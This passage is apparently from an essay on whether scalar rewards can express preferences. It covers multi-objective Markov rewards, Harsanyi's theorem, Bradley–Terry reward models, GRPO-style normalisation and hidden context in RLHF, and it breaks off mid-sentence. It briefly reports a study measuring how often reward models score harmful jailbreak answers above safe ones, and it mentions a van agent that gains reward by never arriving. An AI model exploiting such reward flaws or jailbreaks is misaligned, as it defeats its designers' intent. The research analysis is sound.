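Practising all day and visiting all day each have a utility of 0, and dividing the day has a utility of 4. If she ranks gambles by the expected value of u, she satisfies all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, so a scalar utility can represent her preferences even though a weighted sum cannot. Vamplew and colleagues infer from the limits of linear weighting that a scalar reward may be inadequate, but they need a further argument about how an agent could receive such a utility as a reward.

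Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley consider an agent that should do as well as possible on one objective, provided that it reaches a threshold on another. The agent may reach the threshold and later fall below it, so somebody has to keep a running total for each objective, give no reward during the task, and calculate the reward at the end. This gives the agent little guidance during the task, and Silver and colleagues themselves stress that learning over long periods is impossible without intermediate feedback.

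Bowling and colleagues' method of rewarding each change in utility as it happens doesn't help much in the pianist's case. If she practises in the morning, the lower of her two scores is still 0 at noon, so she gets no reward for the morning. She gets the whole reward of 4 when she makes the afternoon visit, and an agent that can't remember the morning can't predict it.

### Averages and outcomes

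Now suppose she tosses a coin on Friday night, then practises all day if it lands heads and visits all day if it lands tails. This plan averages 5 for music and 5 for friendship, both higher than the divided day's scores. But no actual Saturday scores (5, 5), because she spends each one entirely on practising or entirely on visiting.

Whether the coin toss is better than the divided day depends on whether she averages the scores first and then takes the minimum, or takes the minimum for each outcome first and then averages.

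| Plan | Average music | Average friendship | Minimum of the averages | Average of the minimums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practise all day | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Visit all day | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Divide the day | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Toss a coin between practising and visiting | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The order determines which plan is best under the minimum, but it makes no difference under a weighted sum. If both weights are ½, for instance, the coin toss scores 5 either way.

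The last column gives each plan's expected utility. Ranking plans by the minimum of their averages instead violates independence. Under that rule, practising all day and visiting all day are equally good, since both score 0. Independence then requires a coin toss between them to be as good as either, but the coin toss scores 5.

If her friend is ill this weekend, the last column seems the right one to use. If the coin lands heads and she stays away, it doesn't help him that she would have come on tails. Averages make more sense if she is planning a year of Saturdays and cares only about how much music and friendship the year contains. She can still use expected utility in that case by treating the whole year as one outcome. Over 52 Saturdays, dividing every day gives her totals of 208 each for music and friendship. If she tosses a coin each week, the lower of the two totals will be about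 231 on average, and if she alternates, it will be 260.

### Skalse and Abate's theorem

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, consider an agent with several reward functions, each of which gives every policy an expected return. A rule uses these returns to rank all policies, for example by their lowest return. They prove that, for a large class of such rules, if a single Markov reward produces the same ranking in the same environment with the same discount factor, then some weighted sum of the original rewards produces it too. So when no weights reproduce the ranking, a designer can't reproduce it with any other Markov reward either.

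The proof starts from a record of how often each policy takes each action in each state, with later occasions counting for less according to the discount factor. A policy's expected return is the sum of the entries in its record, each multiplied by the reward for that action in that state.

Suppose the original rewards are for music and friendship, and a single reward R ranks policies the same way as the rule. The rule ranks two policies equally if they have the same return for music and the same return for friendship, so R must also give them equal returns. The return under R therefore depends only on the returns for music and friendship. Moving a given fraction of the way from one policy's record to another's also moves all three returns that fraction of the way. Skalse and Abate show that an environment's policies are varied enough for these two facts to imply that the return under R is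 a weighted sum of the other two, possibly with negative weights.

The theorem covers only rules that depend on average returns, so it doesn't apply to the average of the minimums. Suppose there is a fourth plan, staying in bed, which scores (0, 0), and the pianist practises with probability 0.4, visits with probability 0.4 and stays in bed with probability 0.2. This gamble averages (4, 4), the same as the divided day, but each of its outcomes has a minimum of 0. Every weighted sum gives the gamble and the divided day the same value. However, if each plan is a single action, a reward of 4 for dividing the day and 0 for anything else ranks all four plans, and every gamble over them, by the average of the minimums.

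Skalse and Abate also set a high standard for expressing a task, requiring the reward to rank every pair of policies correctly. A designer who only wants to make one policy optimal can always do so with a Markov reward, provided the policy takes a fixed action in each state, by rewarding the agent whenever it follows the policy. Skalse and Abate require more because agents in complicated environments rarely find the best policy, so the reward must also guide them among worse ones. This reason is sensible, but the standard may be stricter than a designer needs, because misranking two policies that no agent would ever learn does no harm. Skalse and Abate leave open how much an agent could lose by maximising a single reward that only approximates the right ranking.

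### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi published a similar result about groups in 1955. Suppose that each member of a family, and the family as a whole, has a utility function over possible holidays and ranks gambles by expected utility. Suppose also that the family is indifferent between two gambles whenever every member is. Harsanyi proved that the family's utility must then be a weighted sum of the members' utilities.

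Skalse and Abate's theorem has objectives in place of the family members, whole courses of events in place of the holidays, and the return from the single reward in place of the family's utility. It requires a separate proof because Harsanyi assumed finitely many outcomes and considered every possible gamble over them, whereas a reinforcement learning agent may face infinitely many courses of events and can bring about only the gambles that some policy produces.

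Harsanyi's theorem gives conditions that commit a person to fixed weights. For the pianist, these are that she maximises expected utility and that two plans are equally good whenever they have the same average score for music and the same average score for friendship. (Pitis and colleagues relied on a similar condition in their argument about patience.) The coin toss between practising and visiting has the same averages as a day certain to score (5, 5), so by the second condition the two must be equally good.

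Someone who wants music and friendship on the same day will reject this. She can take the smaller of the two amounts in each outcome and then average across outcomes, which is consistent with expected utility but violates the condition on averages. If she instead averages each amount first and then takes the smaller average, she satisfies that condition but violates expected utility. To satisfy both, she must use fixed weights.

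The condition on averages is more persuasive for families than for objectives. If neither of two gambles is better for anybody in the family, it is hard to see who could object to either choice. But music and friendship don't have interests of their own, and the pianist may care how they are combined.

### Priorities, worst cases and thresholds

Skalse and Abate apply their theorem to four rules that a designer might want. The table shows each rule applied to music and friendship, and the special cases in which a single Markov reward can reproduce it.

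| Rule | How it ranks policies | Special cases |
|---|---|---|
| Strict priority | By music, with friendship only breaking exact ties | All policies tie on one objective, or the two objectives always rank policies in the same order or in opposite orders |
| Worst case | By the lower of the two returns | The same objective has the lower return under every policy |
| Counting thresholds | By how many objectives reach a set minimum | Each minimum is one that all policies reach or that none do |
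| Constraint | By friendship up to a set minimum, and by music beyond it | The two objectives rank policies alike, no policy exceeds the minimum, or every policy reaches it |

Outside these cases, the rules can't be reduced to a weighted sum because they require an objective's weight to change. Under the worst-case rule, extra friendship matters only when friendship is the lower score. Under the constraint, only friendship counts until it reaches the minimum, and after that only music counts. When we count thresholds, an improvement that stops just short of the minimum is worth nothing, but the small further improvement that reaches it counts.

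A weighted sum can't represent a strict priority for music over friendship, where friendship only breaks ties. If friendship has any positive weight, a gain in friendship outweighs a small enough loss of music, and an agent that can randomise between policies can make that loss as small as it likes. If friendship has zero weight, it can't break ties.

*Reward is enough* claims that rewards can represent aversion to risk. Suppose that a reward measures money and that the pianist prefers a policy that reliably brings 5 to one that brings 11 or nothing with equal probability, even though the gamble has a higher expected return of 5.5. To make an agent share her caution, a designer might look for a second Markov reward whose return rises with the original return, but more and more slowly. Skalse and Abate prove that no such reward exists if the discount factor is at least 0.5. With such a discount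 factor, two Markov rewards that rank all sequences of states and actions in the same order have returns that differ only in unit and zero point, so they also rank gambles the same way.

The proof covers every sequence of states and actions, including those that are impossible in a particular environment. If only one path leads to each state, the designer can build any attitude to risk into the reward for the last step. But she would need to know the environment in detail, and the reward might not work in another one. So Silver and colleagues are right about risk if the reward can depend on how much the agent has already gained, but not if the reward has to be Markov in an arbitrary environment.

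*The Reward Hypothesis is False* argues that tasks with several objectives and tasks that involve aversion to risk disprove Sutton's hypothesis, because they are natural and easy to describe but no Markov reward expresses them. It adds tasks about what an agent could do, such as always being able to return to its starting point. In a known environment, a designer could list the states from which the agent can't return and penalise them, but Skalse and Abate prove that no single reward function does this in every environment.

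These results refute the hypothesis if "reward" means Markov reward. Without that restriction, a larger state lets a reward express some of the tasks, as it did for the preference for variety. Other tasks conflict with expected utility itself, so a reward can't express them however much memory the state includes.

### A constraint that breaks the axioms

Engineers often state a task as a constrained decision problem, in which the agent maximises the expected return from one reward while keeping the expected return from another above some limit. Bowling and colleagues construct a small example of such a task that violates both independence and continuity. The pianist's three Saturdays can illustrate this too. Suppose she wants the highest average score for music, provided that her average score for friendship is at least 4. She then prefers any plan that meets this condition to any plan that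 doesn't.

She prefers the divided day, at (4, 4), to practising all day, at (10, 0), because only the divided day meets the condition. Now suppose each plan is combined with a full day's visit, at (0, 10), in a gamble settled by a fair coin toss. The gamble between the divided day and the visit averages (2, 7), and the gamble between practising and the visit averages (5, 5). Both gambles meet the condition, so she prefers the second, which gives more music on average. This reversal violates independence, because both gambles include the same chance of the same visit.

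Continuity fails as well. She prefers the divided day to a full day's visit, because both meet the condition and the divided day brings more music. She prefers the visit to practising all day, which doesn't meet the condition. Continuity requires some gamble between the divided day and practising all day to be exactly as good as the visit. No such gamble exists, because the divided day only just meets the condition. Any chance of practising all day, however small, brings the average for friendship below 4 and makes the gamble worse than the visit. With no chance of it, she gets the divided day, which is better than the visit.

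One response is to reject the constrained task as incoherent, because such tasks violate a principle that Bowling and colleagues call sequential consistency. It requires a person to rank two ways of continuing after certain events the same way whether those events have already happened or are only one possibility among several. Independence implies this principle, and they think the principle is much harder to reject than independence.

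Suppose a coin toss on Saturday morning decides whether the pianist's sister drives her to her friend's house for the day (tails) or leaves her free (heads). On Friday, the best plan is to practise all day if she is free, since this plan averages (5, 5) and meets the condition. Once the coin lands heads, the visit is ruled out, so practising all day would give her a friendship score of 0, and her rule now favours dividing the day. If she sticks to Friday's plan, her friend spends the day alone because she would have visited him had the coin landed tails. If she abandons the plan, she could have predicted on Friday that she would.

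The other response is to keep the task and reject independence. Skalse and Abate treat constraints as a natural way of stating what we want, and point out that algorithms for such tasks already exist. A limit on an average is reasonable when it covers many real events. For example, a taxi company that uses too much energy on Monday can make up for it on Tuesday. But the company could instead treat a month of rides as one outcome and assign a low utility to any month in which it exceeds its limit, which is compatible with the axioms.

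Fairness gives a better reason to doubt independence. If the pianist had two ill friends and time to visit only one, she might think the two visits equally good and still prefer to toss a coin, so that each friend has a fair chance. Independence requires her to be indifferent between tossing the coin and simply choosing a friend. Its defenders can reply that a visit after a fair toss is a different outcome from a visit without one. This is plausible here, but distinguishing outcomes in this way also threatened to make transitivity empty.

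A limit on each Saturday seems closer to what she wants than a limit on the average. She could assign a utility of −100 to any day with a friendship score below 4, and give every other day a utility equal to its music score. This satisfies all four axioms, but she would then choose a 97% chance of a divided day and a 3% chance of neglecting her friend over visiting him for certain. If she will not accept any such risk, she needs a strict order of priorities, which a later section discusses.

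### Several rewards with a minimum for each

*On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) studies how much a designer gains by defining acceptable behaviour with limits on expected returns. The designer chooses several Markov rewards and sets a minimum expected return for each. A policy is acceptable if it meets every minimum, so the agent doesn't have to maximise anything.

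This makes it easy to express the pianist's preference for variety, which no single Markov reward could represent. Each slot of practice earns one point for music, each slot with her friend earns one point for friendship, and an acceptable day needs at least one point of each kind. The two mixed days, PV and VP, score (1, 1) and are acceptable. PP scores (2, 0) and VV scores (0, 2), so both fail.

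Miura proves that if none of the policies involves chance, a designer can find rewards and minimums that separate the acceptable policies from the unacceptable ones, unless an acceptable and an unacceptable policy take the same actions in the same states equally often. This happens in Abel and colleagues' example of a state that the agent never reaches. The designer never needs more rewards than there are unacceptable policies.

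This is because each policy's record of actions can be treated as a point in space, and a reward with a minimum cuts this space along a flat surface and keeps only the points on one side. A policy that doesn't involve chance lies at a corner of the region of possible records, so one cut can remove it without removing any acceptable policy. One cut for each unacceptable policy is enough. A single reward allows only one cut, which works only if no average of acceptable policies coincides with an average of unacceptable ones. In the pianist's case, the point halfway between PV and VP is also halfway between PP and VV, so a single cut can't separate the two pairs.

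The method can fail when policies involve chance. Suppose the pianist tosses one coin to decide how to spend the morning and another to decide how to spend the afternoon. She averages one slot of each activity, so she reaches both minimums, although half of her Saturdays will be one-sided. Adding more rewards doesn't help, because her record is exactly halfway between those of PV and VP and so reaches any minimum that both of them reach.

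Bowling and colleagues observe that preferences that can be expressed with several rewards but not with one violate at least one of their five axioms. If she wants variety on each actual Saturday, a single reward that takes the morning into account is enough, and it ranks the two coin tosses below a day that is sure to be mixed.

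## How does reward learning turn comparisons into one score?

A designer often knows what she wants from an agent but can't write it down as a reward. In *The Nature of Preferences*, Lambert prints two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, by different chatbots, and asks which is better. Most readers will have a favourite, but nobody has a formula for scoring poems. In reward learning, people instead compare pairs of options, a program fits a score to their answers, and an agent learns to do what scores highly.

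In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) applied this method to simulated robots and Atari games, after other researchers had tried it on simpler tasks. While the agent acts, a program selects pairs of clips of it, each one or two seconds long. A person watches both clips and reports that she prefers one, that they are equally good, or that she can't compare them. A neural network called the reward model learns to predict her answers by assigning a reward to each step of a clip. The agent adjusts its policy to maximise the predicted reward, which produces new behaviour for her to judge. Contractors took three to five seconds per pair, and about an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip. The program discarded every "can't compare" answer. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) report in *On Generalizing Preference-based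 Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* that this is still common practice, and they propose a model that keeps those answers.

Chatbot developers use a version of this method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. A judge sees a prompt, such as a request for a poem, and picks the better of two answers. The reward model learns from these choices to give each answer one score, and further training makes the chatbot more likely to produce high-scoring answers.

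### From choices to scores

Christiano and colleagues used a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If options i and j have scores rᵢ and rⱼ, the probability that a judge prefers i is

P(i ≻ j) = exp(rᵢ) / (exp(rᵢ) + exp(rⱼ)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rᵢ − rⱼ))).

The probability that the higher-scoring option is preferred depends only on the difference between the two scores. A difference of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Similarly, the gap between two chess players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other.

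Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, set out assumptions that lead to this formula. Every option has a true score. Each judge adds her own bias to each option's score and picks the option with the higher total. She therefore prefers i unless her biases favour j by more than i's lead in true score. If the differences in bias follow a logistic distribution, a bell curve with somewhat heavier tails than the normal one, they give the Bradley–Terry formula. If they follow a normal distribution, they give a model that the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927.

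To fit the scores, the program minimises a loss, which adds up a penalty for every answer:

loss = −Σ ln P(chosen option ≻ rejected option).

If the model gives P a 73% chance of beating V, a judge who picks P adds 0.31 to the loss, and a judge who picks V adds 1.31. For a single pair of options, the loss is lowest when the predicted probability equals the observed share of choices. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, so their model never predicts a choice with more than 95% confidence, and a careless answer on an obvious pair does little damage.

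Suppose that many judges read about the pianist and her ill friend and say how she should spend her Saturday. They choose practice over overtime 88% of the time, and the visit over overtime 73% of the time. If we set O's score to 0, then

r(P) = ln(0.88/0.12) ≈ 2 and r(V) = ln(0.73/0.27) ≈ 1.

P's score is 1 higher than V's, so the model predicts that judges will choose P over V 73% of the time, even though nobody has compared them.

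Now suppose we ask, and only 50% choose P over V. No three scores fit all three figures. With equally many answers for each pair, the best compromise is about 1.54 for P, 1.31 for V and 0 for O. These scores predict that 82% choose P over O, 79% choose V over O and 56% choose P over V, while the actual figures are 88%, 73% and 50%. If we had 100 independent answers for each pair, a fit this poor would occur by chance only about one time in fifty. If we had ten, chance could easily explain the mismatch.

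Replacing the logistic curve with another would not make a single score fit the 50% result. In any model where a bigger lead means a higher chance of winning, P must have a higher score than V because it beats O more often than V does, so P must beat V more than half the time. An observed 65% would be weaker evidence against a single score, since it might only show that the logistic curve has the wrong shape. (Thurstone's curve predicts 71%.) Even the 50% result would not prove that any individual judge lacks a utility function, because it could come from judges who apply different criteria, which the next section discusses.

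### What a difference in score measures

The difference between two scores reflects how reliably people agree about the pair, not necessarily how much the choice matters. Nearly everyone prefers $10 to $9. If every judge does, the loss keeps falling as the two scores move apart, so the difference grows without limit unless the designer prevents it, as Christiano and colleagues did by penalising large parameters in the network. If judges split 60 to 40 over two careers, the scores differ by only 0.4, however much depends on the choice.

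The difference between agreement and importance also matters when the agent faces a risk. The agent maximises its expected score, so it treats the scores as von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities. If P scores 2, V scores 1 and O scores 0, the agent values a coin toss between P and O exactly as much as V. But the pianist in the first section was indifferent between V and a 70% chance of P, and would turn down the coin toss. The judges never compared gambles, so their answers are no evidence that V lies halfway between P and O.

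Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs to rank answers correctly, because its purpose is to identify good ones. Correct ranking is enough when a program writes ten answers and keeps the one with the highest score, but it is not generally enough for training that raises an average score. A change that makes some answers better and others worse may raise the average on one scale and lower it on another that ranks the answers in the same order.

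Christiano and colleagues also assumed that the score of a clip is the sum of the rewards for its steps. This builds a version of the reward hypothesis into the fit. Suppose that judges compare whole days, each with two slots, and, like the pianist, always prefer a mixed day to one that repeats the same activity. If they see every pair of days equally often, a model that adds up a reward for each slot will reward practice and visits equally and predict a 50% chance of either day being preferred in every pair. Its loss will be high, but it will still return a set of rewards. Chatbot training usually avoids this problem because the reward model scores a whole answer at once.

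### The constants that comparisons leave open

We can add 10 to the scores of P, V and O without changing any prediction. This does no harm when all the options are on one scale, because their order and the gaps between their scores stay the same.

Comparisons between answers to the same prompt don't determine how scores compare across prompts. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, gives a short proof that adding a different constant for each prompt leaves every predicted preference unchanged, because the constant cancels when we subtract one answer's score from the other's. Suppose two poems score 6 and 5, and two answers to a question about income tax score 2 and 1. Adding 100 to both tax scores fits the judges' choices equally well, so we cannot tell from the data whether the better poem is a better piece of work than the better tax answer. In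 both cases, the gap of 1 means that 73% of judges would choose the higher-scoring answer, which measures how much judges agree rather than how much a good poem or correct tax advice is worth.

The same is true of activities. If judges compare only scales with sonatas, and short visits with long ones, we can raise the scores of both kinds of practice together as far as we like. In the earlier example, P and V were on a common scale because judges had compared each with O. A chain of comparisons like this can put any two options on a common scale, but their relative scores are only as accurate as the comparisons in the chain. For example, if judges had preferred V to O 88% of the time, P and V would have received equal scores.

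Sun and colleagues contrast two uses of the Bradley–Terry model that differ in how well the comparisons link the items being scored. On Chatbot Arena, people vote between answers from two chatbots, and each chatbot receives one score. The site's data covered 130 chatbots and more than 1.7 million votes, so each chatbot was compared over 26,000 times on average. The data for a reward model typically contain only half as many comparisons as answers, because each answer is compared only once, with one other answer.

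Such data can't determine a separate score for each answer. The reward model instead computes scores from features of the text, so what it learns from one pair can affect its scores for another. It will give a number to any poem and any tax answer, and one will be higher. But if judges have compared only answers to the same prompt, the difference in overall level between poem scores and tax scores comes from how the network happens to generalise.

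Sun and colleagues see no inherent advantage in having judges compare only answers to the same prompt. Comparisons across prompts would supply the missing links between scores for different prompts, provided that judges knew what standard to apply. How well an answer serves its user is a covering value in Chang's sense, and by that standard a charming poem plainly beats tax advice that would lead to a fine. A common scale based on this standard would measure how well each answer does its job, but it would not determine how much a designer should care about poems compared with taxes.

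### Combining tasks of different kinds

A chatbot rarely has to choose between writing a poem and answering a tax question, because the user has already chosen. But training on either task changes the same network, so an adjustment that improves its poems may make its tax advice worse.

A popular training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), avoids comparing scores across prompts. The chatbot writes a group of answers to each prompt, and the program converts each answer's reward into an advantage:

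advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. If three poems score 2, 4 and 6, their advantages are −1, 0 and 1. Three tax answers that score 101, 102 and 103 have the same advantages. Subtracting the mean removes the constant that the comparisons couldn't determine, and dividing by the standard deviation removes the unit. Scores of 3.00, 3.01 and 3.02 also become −1, 0 and 1, so a trivial difference between answers to one prompt can count as much as a serious difference between answers to another.

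After this step, the relative influence of poems and taxes depends largely on the mix of training tasks. If three quarters of the prompts are about tax and the rest are about poetry, tax has roughly three times as much influence on the network. By choosing the mix, the designer sets a trade-off without stating how many good poems are worth one correct tax return. She may not know what that trade-off is, because a prompt whose answers all receive the same reward has no effect. Once the chatbot answers every easy tax question correctly, those questions stop affecting training, and the effective mix shifts towards prompts that are still difficult for it.

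Further problems arise when each answer has several rewards, such as one for correctness and one for format. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) criticise the usual practice of adding the rewards and then normalising the total. With two answers and two pass-or-fail checks, if one answer passes neither check and the other passes one, their advantages are −0.71 and 0.71. The advantages are the same if the second answer passes both checks. They instead normalise each reward separately and then add the results, so passing both checks earns an advantage of 1.41.

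They report better results on all three kinds of task they tried. With their method, a small language model learning to call external programs reached higher rewards for both correctness and format over five runs than with GRPO. Just leaving out the division by the standard deviation gave the same gain in correctness, but the model then failed to learn the format. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, their method raised the accuracy of two models by up to 6.3% and 2.3% and kept more of the answers short.

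Their claim that the method can distinguish among three answers with the same total is mistaken, at least when the rewards have equal weights. If two answers pass only the first check and one passes only the second, the normalised scores are 0.58, 0.58 and −1.15 on the first check and −0.58, −0.58 and 1.15 on the second, so each answer's scores add up to zero. *BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on image captions, more carefully claims that answers with equal totals need not have equal advantages in general, which is correct because the rewards may have different spreads.

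*Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) objects that normalising rewards separately still produces a weighted sum within each group of answers. Dividing a reward by its standard deviation gives it a weight. If one answer in eight is correct and four in eight have the right format, correctness gets about one and a half times the weight of format. These weights vary from prompt to prompt without anyone choosing them.

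The method therefore has the same trouble with balanced options. Suppose an agent proposes three plans for the pianist's Saturday, with scores for music and friendship of (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). The music and friendship scores have the same spread, so they receive equal weight, and the (4, 4) plan is the only one with a negative advantage. Training would make that plan less likely, although it is the one she wants. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), which trains agents to act as caregivers, raises a similar worry about safety. An agent that scores 8 for reaching its goal but commits a safety violation could have a higher advantage than one that scores 5 and stays safe.

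Setting the weights by hand doesn't always help. Liu and colleagues found that when one objective is much easier than another, a model often concentrates on the easy one whatever the weights are. They recommend counting the easier reward only when the harder one has reached a threshold. *SAW* (2026) shows that objectives can also progress at different speeds. With equal weights, the reward for correct tool use soon levelled off while the reward for format kept changing. Ghari, Sciabola and Wang (2025), in *Iterative Foundation Model Fine-Tuning on Multiple Rewards*, train a separate copy of the model for each objective and repeatedly merge the copies, but they assume the weights are already known. These methods may help a designer reach the trade-off she wants, but she has to choose it herself.

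### Changing the judges to fit the model

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to make preference models describe people better by changing how people made their judgements instead of changing the models. Participants learned the rules of a game in which a delivery van loses a point for each move, gains one for each coin and earns 50 for reaching its destination. They then compared pairs of short paths.

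People can sensibly judge such a path in at least two ways. They can add up the points scored so far, as the model of Christiano and colleagues does, or they can ask how good the decisions were, which in this game means finding the best final score the van can still reach. A path that collects a coin but leads away from the destination rates well by the first rule but badly by the second. The experimenters tried to steer some participants towards each rule and did not steer a control group.

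The table shows how often people's answers agreed with each rule, first in the control group and then in the group steered towards that rule.

| What the experimenters did | People per group | Points so far | Quality of decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed the relevant figures for each path | 39–43 | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Taught people to apply the rule | 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
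| Taught the rule, then switched to a new game | 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Changed only the question | 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

In the last experiment, the control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" and the others answered either "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" Only the question about outcomes made a significant difference. In a further version, where tunnels sent the van to random places, the experimenters tried the question about decision-making again and a new one, "Which path do you prefer to start with?" Neither significantly increased agreement with its intended rule. Displaying the figures had a large effect, but it required the experimenters to know the true rewards, which a designer who uses reward learning doesn't know. The other experiments were small. The tests of accuracy also treated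 the answers as independent, although ten people supplied about 500 of them, so the results are probably less certain than the reported significance levels indicate.

Steering people usually led to better learned rewards. But although people who had learned to judge by points so far followed that rule more closely, the rewards fitted to their answers often led to poor driving. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to another unfixed constant. If two paths have the same number of steps, adding the same amount to the reward for every step doesn't change the comparison between them. It can still change what the van should do, because a van rewarded for every step can collect more by never arriving. Performance improved when the experimenters added 50 artificial comparisons in which only one of the two paths ended early at the destination.

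Whether such steering is legitimate depends on what it changes. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues intend to change only how people express their preferences, not the preferences themselves. They could partly control this in the game because they had taught everyone the scoring rules. Nobody can teach such rules for poems or friendships, and teaching judges how to answer may also change what they care about.

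There is a good case for making the question clearer. "Which path do you prefer?" leaves unclear whether people should judge results or decisions, so two people who agree about everything may answer differently. A more specific question supplies the covering value that a comparison needs. Clarifying the question also wouldn't replace an uninfluenced answer, since earlier studies that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite found that people change their answers when they think they are training a machine.

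Teaching judges a rule they don't accept is harder to defend. People rated how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed). Those taught to judge by decisions gave an average of 6.3, while those taught to judge by points so far gave 4.2. The control groups' answers also matched the rule about decisions more often. A designer who trains people to count points because that model is simpler to fit collects answers that many of them would not give on their own.

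Training judges also removes evidence about whether the Bradley–Terry model fits. Suppose judges are split evenly between P and V, and a designer teaches them to award points to each activity and choose the higher total. If 73% then choose P, the model will fit perfectly, but only because the training removed the even split that counted against it. The designer would do better to keep a group of untrained judges, as the experimenters did, and treat any disagreement between the groups as a reason to doubt the single score.

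## What is lost when judgements rest on different criteria?

Suppose the pianist teaches a program to plan her Saturdays by telling it which of two activities she prefers. When she has just spoken to her friend, she judges P, V and O by how much each would help him. After a good lesson she thinks about her playing, and when a bill arrives she thinks about money. The program receives her answers but not the criterion behind each one. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a judgement but is not available to the reward model. The mathematics is the same whether the criterion varies within one judge or between judges.

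### Averaging over hidden context

The table gives the utility of each Saturday under each criterion. (The numbers come from a proof by Siththaranjan and colleagues about three unnamed options.)

| What she has in mind | Share of occasions | V | P | O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her friend | 60% | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| Her music | 30% | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Money | 10% | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Average utility | | 6 | 2.8 | 2 |

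V has the highest average. She also prefers V to P on 60% of occasions, V to O on 60%, and P to O on 90%. But if she compares every pair equally often, the Bradley–Terry model gives P a score of 1.17, V a score of 1.03 and O a score of 0, so a program that maximises the score will recommend that she practise.

This happens because the loss is lowest when each option's predicted wins, added up over its opponents, equal its actual wins. V wins 0.6 of its comparisons against P and 0.6 of those against O, a total of 1.2. P's total is 0.4 + 0.9 = 1.3, and O's is 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5. Raising an option's score raises its predicted wins, so the option with the most actual wins, P, must get the highest score.

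Ranking options by their total wins is a voting rule called the Borda count. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that standard preference learning ranks options by Borda count, whatever the hidden context is. Their proof assumes unlimited answers, spread evenly over all pairs, and a model that can give each option any score. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) points out that real reward models learn from few comparisons and have to generalise across prompts, so they follow the rule only approximately.

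P comes first only because it beats O so reliably. V would come first if O were not on the list, or if she compared P with O less than half as often as the other pairs. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) point out more generally in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* that a reward model's scores depend on which options the judges happened to compare. V beats every other option head to head, which makes it a Condorcet winner, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that Borda can fail to select such an option.

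Borda preserves any preference that holds under every criterion. If she always prefers a shift at $30 an hour to the same shift at $20, the better-paid shift beats the other and does at least as well against everything else, so its total is higher. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) proves a theorem of this kind. *AllotNet* (2026), which models moral judgements about humanitarian aid, claims that Borda can rank a dominated option highest. That claim therefore seems wrong, at least under the theorem's conditions.

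It is less clear that the highest average is the right standard. An average of 6 for V makes sense only if a 10 for helping her friend and a 3 for musical progress are in the same unit, which a pluralist may deny. The Borda count doesn't need a shared unit because, as Siththaranjan and colleagues show, it averages an option's position among the alternatives under each criterion instead of its utility. V's lead of 7 over P when she thinks of her friend therefore counts as one place, the same as P's lead of 1 over O when she thinks of music. They observe that giving less weight to extreme utilities may be good or bad. But an option's position depends on which alternatives are on the list, and it is hard to see why adding a few dull ways to earn money should affect whether she visits her friend.

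Hidden context is harmless if it adds random noise to each option's utility, independently and with the same distribution for every option. The scores then rank options by average utility, given a mild condition on the noise. Passing moods might work like this. Criteria usually don't, because they favour particular options. Thinking about money, for example, favours overtime.

Even if her criteria do share a unit, a different learning method won't always recover the average utilities. Suppose practice always has a utility of 0, while a visit has a utility of 3 on half of occasions and −1 on the other half, for an average of 1. If the visit's utilities were 1 and −3 instead, its average would be −1. She would choose each option half the time in both cases, so we can't tell from her choices which has the higher average.

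Her choices between pairs may not reveal her criteria either. If she ranks the Saturdays P, V, O half the time and O, V, P the other half, she chooses each option in any pair equally often. The same happens if her two rankings are P, O, V and V, O, P. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a general result that pairwise choices can't identify hidden types of judge, and that doing so requires rankings of three or more answers. In this example, a single complete ranking would be enough to distinguish the two cases, since V is always in the middle in the first and O in the second.

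### Helpful answers and harmless answers

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested their theory on HH-RLHF, a collection of chatbot conversations. In half of the comparisons, people had picked the more helpful and honest of two answers, and in the other half, the less harmful one. A reward model trained on both halves could at first infer the criterion from the prompt, because most prompts in the second half were attempts to provoke bad behaviour. To hide the criterion, the researchers used the language model GPT-3.5 to relabel a random half of the data by the opposite criterion.

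They then tested reward models on jailbreaks, prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. For each jailbreak, they checked whether the model gave a higher score to a harmful answer or a safe one. They also measured how often its scores matched people's judgements about which answer to an ordinary prompt was more helpful.

| Reward model | Criteria in the data | Harmful answer scored higher | Agreement on helpfulness |
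|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single score | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single score | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distribution, ranked by its low end | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The last row uses their proposed remedy, distributional preference learning. The model predicts a range of possible utilities for each answer instead of one score. In one version it learns a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each answer, and the probability that a judge prefers a to b is

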